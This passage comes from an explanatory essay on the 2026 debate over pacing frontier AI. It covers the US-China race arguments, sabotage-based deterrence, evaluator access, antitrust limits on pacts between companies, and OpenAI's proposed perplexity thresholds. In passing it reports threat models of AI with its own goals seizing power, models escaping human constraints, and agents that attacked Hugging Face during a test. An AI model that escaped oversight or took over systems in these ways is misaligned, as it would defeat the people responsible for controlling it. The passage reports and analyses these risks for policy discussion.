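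Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its design. Expensive licensing would hurt a small company more than a large one. A limit on the pace at the frontier would hurt the leader first, because its rivals could keep going until they caught up. A pact that fixed everyone's relative position would suit the leader best. Careful drafting does less to answer the objection about officials, since a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous model is also strong enough to punish a company the government dislikes. Amodei's proposal includes a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions, but it would depend on the same officials following it.

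Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected to concentrated control of AI before the 2026 quarrel. In a public letter in July 2025, he contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" with what he described as others' wish to direct superintelligence centrally. His argument is about who should hold powerful AI rather than how fast it should improve, so someone could accept it and still want a slower pace. It conflicts with a slowdown only if enforcing the slowdown requires letting only a few people or organizations control the most capable models.

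David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that any company was free to slow down and questioned Amodei's motives. His reply led the ChinaTalk participants to discuss whether the threat of product liability lawsuits would make companies careful enough, and how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. Liability has the advantage of applying to every company without a pact between them. But it works by making a company pay for harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe larger than its own value. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Slowing down would set back medicine, and its advocates have to argue that the reduction in danger is worth it.

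### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Scholars of rhetoric have accused company leaders of benefiting from the belief that AI can't be slowed. *The Compulsory Imaginary* supports this with a close reading of two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. It finds that both essays present AI as humanity's destination and mention risks in a way that leaves their optimistic story intact, giving readers the impression that the future depends on companies like theirs.

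Close reading can show how a text persuades, but not whether it persuaded anyone or whether its author was sincere. Two essays are also a small sample, chosen because their authors run leading companies, and both predate the events of 2026. An analyst applying the same method to the September essay would find the familiar story of progress at the start, followed by a demand that the earlier essays give no reason to expect.

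In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifesto-like texts by accelerationists, by people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, and by critics who focus on present harms such as discrimination. For each group, they asked what future it wants, what it thinks is wrong with society now, how it sees science and technology, and how much power it thinks people have over AI. They found that critics of AI can be fatalistic too. Telling readers that building AI will certainly cause extinction, or that corporate power will certainly lead to exploitation, leaves them with as little to do as promising them certain abundance.

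The study's finding depends on which texts the two researchers chose to represent each group, and a manifesto is usually more extreme than its readers. Still, the finding is some evidence against the idea that only people who profit from AI call its course inevitable. Amodei had made a similar complaint in January, when he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Later in the same essay, he claimed that nobody could substantially slow AI down, but he didn't consider whether this belief might also be false and self-fulfilling.

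Critics have accused AI companies of self-interest both for saying that AI can't be slowed and for saying that it should be. Both accusations could be right, since a company might benefit from the belief that AI is inevitable while it is raising money, and from a slowdown once it is ahead. But if either statement can count as evidence of greed, a company's motives don't show whether a slowdown is possible. They are a reason to give less weight to what executives say and more to what they do against their own interests.

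### Conduct since September

The companies kept developing AI. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, three days before Pachocki's post. On the day of the post, the company also reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). According to The Indian Express, OpenAI had paused Astra's training for just over two weeks before releasing it, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, Freedom Bunker reports, although Hassabis had supported a slower pace and a Google executive had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. Musk's company had raised $20 billion earlier in the year to speed up its work, and Anthropic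 continued to prepare its share sale.

None of this proves the leaders were insincere. In an assurance game, a company that wants everyone to slow down will keep racing until it trusts the others to stop, so it behaves the same way as a company that only wants good publicity. Steps a company can take without waiting for its rivals are therefore better evidence of its sincerity.

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It had begun waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei asked Congress to require every company to wait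 60 to 90 days.

The promise to admit evaluators has gone less smoothly. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz judges that the companies haven't given them the same access as employees. He attributes this to the difficulty and expense of protecting trade secrets rather than to bad faith. The shortfall still suggests that larger agreements may be hard to carry out, because evaluator access was the easiest of Amodei's three steps and the one he could take alone.

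Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible, and he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

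The same model gives larger effects for the waiting period. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule applies to every improvement in an AI model, however small.

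Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still barely change when the world gets dangerous AI. A company acting alone can give up a lot for very little delay, which is why Amodei has turned to Congress and Lifland to an international agreement.

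## Rivalry between the United States and China as a reason to race

The argument that others will build AI if one developer stops is especially hard to answer when the developers are countries. Amodei, for example, warns that authoritarian governments would carry on if democracies stopped. A company that holds back can hope its government will restrain its competitors, but no government has authority over both the United States and China.

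### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing China in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and expected AI to take over AI research soon afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his prediction that progress would then become so fast that a lead of a few months could mean the difference between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. It also quotes his view that, within years, armies without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed", and that even nuclear weapons might not protect a country, because its rival could have better sensors and thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

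A lead that large would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with this advantage could make its rule permanent, so that a country that lost the race would never get another chance.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to move fast partly so that it could slow down later for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for example by doing extra work on alignment. He thought that once an American victory was certain, Washington could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on who could build superintelligence.

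US officials have made similar arguments. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He suggested that even America's large defense budget would not protect it if China won (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

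People can accept this case without being sure that China will build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, give an example of how a government might reason. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build it instead, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds, because that carries the lower risk of disaster. This conclusion depends heavily on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If extinction were more than twice as bad as Chinese domination, and China could be trusted to keep control of its AI, the United States should hold back.

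### Whether a lead would be decisive

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that a country that controls it when its competitors don't has a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some rival is racing or will race. The paper doesn't dispute that AGI may come soon, and AI progress since 2025 has made that harder to dispute.

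They do question whether being first would be decisive. A country whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale of capability might dominate a country at level 15, but not one at level 29. So the advantage would come from a large lead, and several things tend to keep leads small. A follower can copy methods that have already worked and train its models on the leader's outputs. Spies can steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can withstand the most capable state hackers. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture however clever their designer is. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow American ones closely to superintelligence, just as other countries followed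 the United States to the atomic bomb.

Bessent himself has given evidence that a lead is hard to keep. On September 15 he told a House committee that Chinese developers "distill" American models (train a model on a stronger model's answers), which he called "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. A week earlier, three US agencies had accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of data that models process) from American systems since at least late 2024. Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc* reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation and credited the country's own technological strength.

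If the American accusation is right, Chinese companies benefit when American companies move faster. Racing then speeds up the arrival of more capable AI in both countries without adding much to the American lead. Better protection for American models might extend that lead more than faster training would.

Supporters of racing can answer that copying takes time, and that self-improving AI might turn a short lead into a long one before anyone could copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. This makes a decisive lead less likely but doesn't rule it out, and they call their own doubts inconclusive. Experts also disagree about whether nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's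 view that countermeasures could protect a country's missiles and submarines even from superintelligence. They add that people who speculate about this may understand as little as gorillas would if they wondered how humans could defeat them.

### What winning would be worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a hostile country with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. But they argue that racing would create so many other dangers that even the likely winner should avoid it. They list five kinds of catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

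- AI with goals of its own takes power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to take power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand control to AI because competition rewards those who do.

Making AI obedient would directly prevent only one of the catastrophes, a takeover by AI with its own goals. The catastrophes have largely separate causes, so moderate risks can add up to a large one. If each of five catastrophes had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

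Racing also weakens the safety research that supporters of a race rely on. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a test does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Governments also need time to pass laws and settle disputes, and better AI can speed up only part of that work.

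Supporters of racing can reply with Bostrom's plan of hurrying to a capable model and then pausing, but a close race leaves little time for the pause. They can also argue that the United States would face most of these dangers anyway if China raced alone, so it may as well compete. Whether this second argument is right depends on what China is doing and how it would respond to American restraint.

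Winning could also endanger the democracy that Americans want to protect. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat every foreign army would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over everyone else in the United States. Aschenbrenner hoped that the country's constitutional tradition would restrain them. But a race encourages the government to work quickly and secretly, which makes it hard for Congress and the courts to supervise the project. Even so, someone who thinks American institutions have even a moderate chance of controlling the winners has a reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, though a weaker reason than if democracy were certain to survive.

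### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race for superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and have a strong reason to attack the project's data centers before the work was finished.

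The United States could avoid provoking an attack if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then China wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to beat it. The United States could try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because the United States loses its lead if China can steal its model, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

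The same belief implies a greater danger of losing control. For AI to overpower every military before rivals could catch up, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to adapt their methods of controlling it. If they lost control, even the military of the country that built the AI couldn't stop it.

Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman see the race as an assurance game. In their example, a country gets 10 points if neither races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, a country should race only if it is more than about 89% sure that its rival is racing.

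Supporters of racing have a good answer to the claim that an unaware China is no threat. China might not see the importance of superintelligence today but see it in two years, as Aschenbrenner expected, and a head start would then be valuable. Beliefs also come in degrees, and a 20% chance of a decisive advantage might persuade the United States to race without persuading China to attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that preventive war is likely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

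Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works best against people who believe, as Bessent said, that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. It is weaker against someone who thinks AI probably won't be decisive, but that person also has less reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to win.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also say that a bid for superintelligence would provoke an attack, and they want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a military contractor. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Wang had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement two months earlier that America must win the AI war.

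"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one country builds superintelligence, that country will either control it and dominate the others or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war.

A country could start by spying on its rival's project. If the project looked dangerous, it could have hackers or insiders quietly sabotage the training so that the finished model performed badly. It could then openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and fire missiles only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think defense would be impractical, because burying a large data center could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the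 total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. If every government expected sabotage, none would try to build superintelligence, and the world would delay it without long treaty negotiations.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because China could watch it by satellite and wouldn't wait for it to succeed. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. They write that a treaty would be "toothless" without a way to verify compliance. This is the main reply to Katzke and Futerman, who think governments can build a system for checking that neither side is developing superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would help a country demand them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether countries would keep an agreement without that threat.

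Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence by sabotage could gain time but doubt that it would last. Saboteurs need large data centers to attack, but better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build equally capable models without them. Cyberattacks may also stop working if companies use AI to repair weaknesses in their software. That would leave only missiles, and a government might fire them at a data center that it wrongly suspected. One side also might not know how far it can go before the other attacks.

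That line would be hard to draw even with good intentions. AI companies develop new models in the same kinds of data centers that serve their customers, and each model may be only somewhat better than the last. A rival might not see any single step that clearly justified an attack before the AI became too capable to stop.

Critics say that governments wouldn't dare attack a nuclear power's data centers, and that such attacks could lead to nuclear war. Both criticisms could be right at different times if leaders ignored the threat for years and then panicked when it became obvious. But if fear of sabotage did deter both countries, it would undermine the claim that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, because two hostile governments would be delaying it without trusting each other.

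### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, examined whether China was racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his finding that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence about investment showed that it was. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

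China's published plans support that view. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, reports that the government's main AI plan, called AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It prioritizes spreading AI through many industries, strengthening the economy and dealing with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 only says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A government needs its officials and companies to follow its public plans, so the plans are good evidence of what it wants them to work on. But they are poor evidence about secret military work, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed.

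Other official statements are more ambitious. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping, China's leader, ordering the country in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". These statements show that China wants to be a leader in AI, but not that it expects one system to decide the contest permanently.

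Spending is better evidence than speeches of whether China is racing to build AGI, because it is harder to fake. Transformer reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China may be unable to spend more effectively because American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips. But the Chinese government had also made no effort to gather the country's computing power into one project. This is stronger evidence that it isn't racing than the low spending is, because a government that was short of chips and thought AGI would decide its survival would have a strong reason to pool them.

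The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but that doesn't show that the Chinese government shares their aim or will fund the work. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to build it. Several prominent ones think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world, so they see less reason to devote all their resources to larger language models.

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The Straits Times described China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as nearly as powerful as American models at a fraction of the price. The small gap shows that Chinese companies can follow quickly, which is a problem for Americans who hope to slow down alone and stay ahead. But it is little evidence of China's intentions, because China would try to close the gap whether it wanted military dominance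 or cheap software for its factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the publication of so many models as a sign that nobody is racing to AGI, since a racer would want to keep its best work secret. That is reasonable, but a company that is behind may give its models away to win customers and stop once it takes the lead.

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay is better evidence of what leaders are willing to discuss than an article by an independent scholar would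 be. But the government might want to restrain AI because it fears losing control, or it might have just realized how powerful superintelligence would be and decide to get it first. What China does with its chips over the next year or two will be better evidence of which is true.

Some people think the race is real. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes a barely controlled AI race between the two superpowers and another between companies (Ferguson (2026)). Ferguson and Ó hÉigeartaigh may partly be describing different things. China and the United States clearly compete over chips, customers and military uses of AI, and they could do so for decades without either trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. But this competition gives both countries the skills and mutual suspicion they would need for the more dangerous race to superintelligence.

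### The American position in autumn 2026

Trump rejected the AI companies' calls for a slowdown in September. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. If the lead was as secure as he suggested, the country could slow down a little and still stay ahead, as Aschenbrenner had planned.

He later softened his tone, accepting that AI might need limits without giving up the argument that competition with China made strong ones too risky. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

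Bessent's position was also more mixed than his remark about the day after tomorrow suggested. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). But he told the House committee in September that the administration had spent six months on a framework for pursuing innovation and safety together. He also wanted more American open-source models to compete with Chinese ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

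The American government encourages companies to publish open-source models, which Chinese companies can download too. The Trump administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected AI to give its sole owner power over the world would be unlikely to do these things. Rendall and colleagues infer that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. Its policy makes more sense if it is competing for customers. When David Sacks was a White House adviser, he defined winning as the world running on American rather than Chinese technology.

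What officials say about China also depends on whom they are trying to persuade. The Straits Times thought Bessent's September remarks were aimed at Americans who didn't want data centers near their homes. He made them about two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, so the tough language could also have been a bargaining tactic. Companies have their own reasons to talk about China. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

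### How each country affects the other

Some Chinese commentators make the same argument as the Americans, but with the United States as the threat. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, accused Washington of militarizing AI and seeking to dominate the world with it. NDTV Profit quotes him saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", which he gave as the reason China was so committed to leading. Gao doesn't speak for the government, whose foreign ministry called for cooperation the day after Bessent's remarks. Even so, Americans could cite Gao, and Chinese officials Bessent, as proof that the other country is racing.

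American talk of a race may also weaken the people in China who favor restraint. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan began by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said at a meeting there that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

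Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on how one country's racing affects the other. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs for racing to reflect the dangers of a race and their doubts about a decisive advantage. In the revised game, each country gets 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it still gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. They point out that racing is no longer strictly better whatever the rival does, because a country whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether or not it races.

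But on those payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. If China's choice were fixed, the United States should therefore race whenever there was any chance that China would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it isn't fixed, because American racing would make Chinese racing more likely. Call the chance that China races *a* if the United States holds back and *b* if it races. Holding back then gives the United States 3 − 3*a* points on average, and racing gives it 3 − 2*b*, so holding back is better when

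*b* > 1.5*a*

If there is a 20% chance that China would race even if the United States held back, restraint is better as long as American racing would raise that chance above 30%. If the chance is 40%, the threshold is 60%. If it is more than two in three, no increase is large enough, and the United States should race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. They also note that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between both countries is worse than losing to China, the United States should hold back even if it is certain that China will race. Someone who regards Chinese domination as being as bad as extinction would reject that premise.

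*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing usually avoid this calculation by claiming that China would race whatever the United States did. Bessent's "China won't pause" is such a claim. The public evidence shows that China is able to race, but it is much weaker evidence that China has decided to. It also can't show how China would respond to an offer of mutual restraint. The United States could find out by making such an offer, without slowing down first.

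## Attempts to coordinate a slower pace

Before a company or country can offer its rivals mutual restraint, it has to decide what everyone would give up and how to verify it. People have proposed several ways to do this, and each removes a different obstacle to slowing down.

### Promises, standards, inspections and laws

The simplest way to coordinate a slowdown is a conditional promise, in which a company agrees to slow down if its rivals do. Suppose five companies publish their terms. The first will pause for three months if at least one other company does, the second and third if at least two others do, the fourth if at least three others do, and the fifth only if all the others do. None of them will pause alone, but all five can pause together because that meets every company's terms. If the fifth backs out, the other four can still pause.

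Conditional promises remove the danger of stopping alone, which may be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Vague terms weaken these promises in either game. Anthropic's June 2026 offer, for example, depends on several well-funded laboratories near the frontier agreeing to stop, and anyone who wants to keep going can argue that an important one has not agreed.

Shared standards remove that excuse by setting in advance the conditions for starting and ending a slowdown. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work once they learn of the failure. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a legal duty.

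Outside inspection reduces secrecy, so companies that keep their commitments can prove it and those that plan to cheat risk being caught. Liability makes carelessness more expensive without requiring rivals to agree, but companies pay only after the damage is done.

Only a law can bind a company that refuses to make any promises. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage in which Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method for this reason. A national law does not bind foreign rivals, so restraining them requires a treaty or control over something they need, such as chips.

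### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 combines most of these methods in three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order.

In the first step, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment staff, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any later promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

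A promise is more credible if keeping it requires a sacrifice. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) observes that Anthropic's promise requires it to give up money, secrecy and freedom of action, whereas the other two steps would also bind its competitors. But Karpf rejects the comparison between evaluators and bank supervisors in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), because bank supervisors have influence only when the government can punish a bank severely. An evaluator at Anthropic can report its findings but cannot impose penalties.

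The evaluators' independence is also open to question. The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR showed some independence in November 2026, when it wrote that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore has to trust METR's account of evidence it cannot see.

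On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and none of its four requirements limits how fast the companies develop AI.

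Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such a pact, describes one possible checkpoint. Once a model could break into software at more than a certain rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certificates before training it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how much they use AI to improve AI.

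By November 30 Amodei wanted Congress to write much of this into law, because he thought voluntary action would not be enough. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and officials could use a defined procedure to block training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Finally, officials could stop any model whose safety and security lagged behind its capabilities.

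The most important part of this is that it includes internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and a model that never goes on sale can still help design its successor. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own decisions.

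The third step is an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements Amodei described, in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through an international standards body. An even harder one would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

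Before negotiating the harder agreements, he would widen the American lead with tighter limits on chip exports and better protection of American models against theft and distillation. He thinks a larger lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to bargain. That timeline is hard to reconcile with his warning that misaligned agents might be able to take over huge numbers of computers within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, the speed limit would arrive years after it was first needed, and the United States and its allies would have to rely on the first two steps until then.

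China may also see little reason to bargain with a country that is trying to hold it back. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to keep China out of AI governance.

### The dispute over competition law

Amodei's second step could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and deals to limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of the rest. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to improve AI more slowly as a limit on output, and that a safety reason would then be unlikely to save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that bidding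 on price would endanger the public.

Companies run much less legal risk if they agree to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. A federal law on joint research already partly protects some of these ventures.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes how Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits. Altman didn't want to wait for a waiver, but he welcomed federal safety standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call Amodei's request "a ruse". They set out a way to hold safety talks before any waiver is granted. Il Foglio points out that if three fierce competitors in any other industry agreed on how fast to improve their products, people would call it a cartel.

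The critics are right that companies don't need an antitrust waiver to admit evaluators, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably would need one to jointly promise to hold back their next models for three months. A narrow waiver, with officials present at the talks, would be harder to abuse than a general exemption. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a pact, and American courts generally let competitors lobby for a law together. The waiver therefore matters mainly until Congress passes such a law.

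### OpenAI's proposed limit

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI gets ahead of people, rather than how quickly it improves, as Amodei wants. They would raise the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman thinks society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time they passed a threshold, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior.

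A threshold needs a scale, and OpenAI's choice is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or a piece of one. Suppose a passage has *N* tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

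and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%. The changes look small, but GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and the latest models have transformed mathematics and computer security. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This uncertainty is a reason to pause development at intervals and check what models can do, but also to doubt that anyone can pick a safe stopping point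 in advance.

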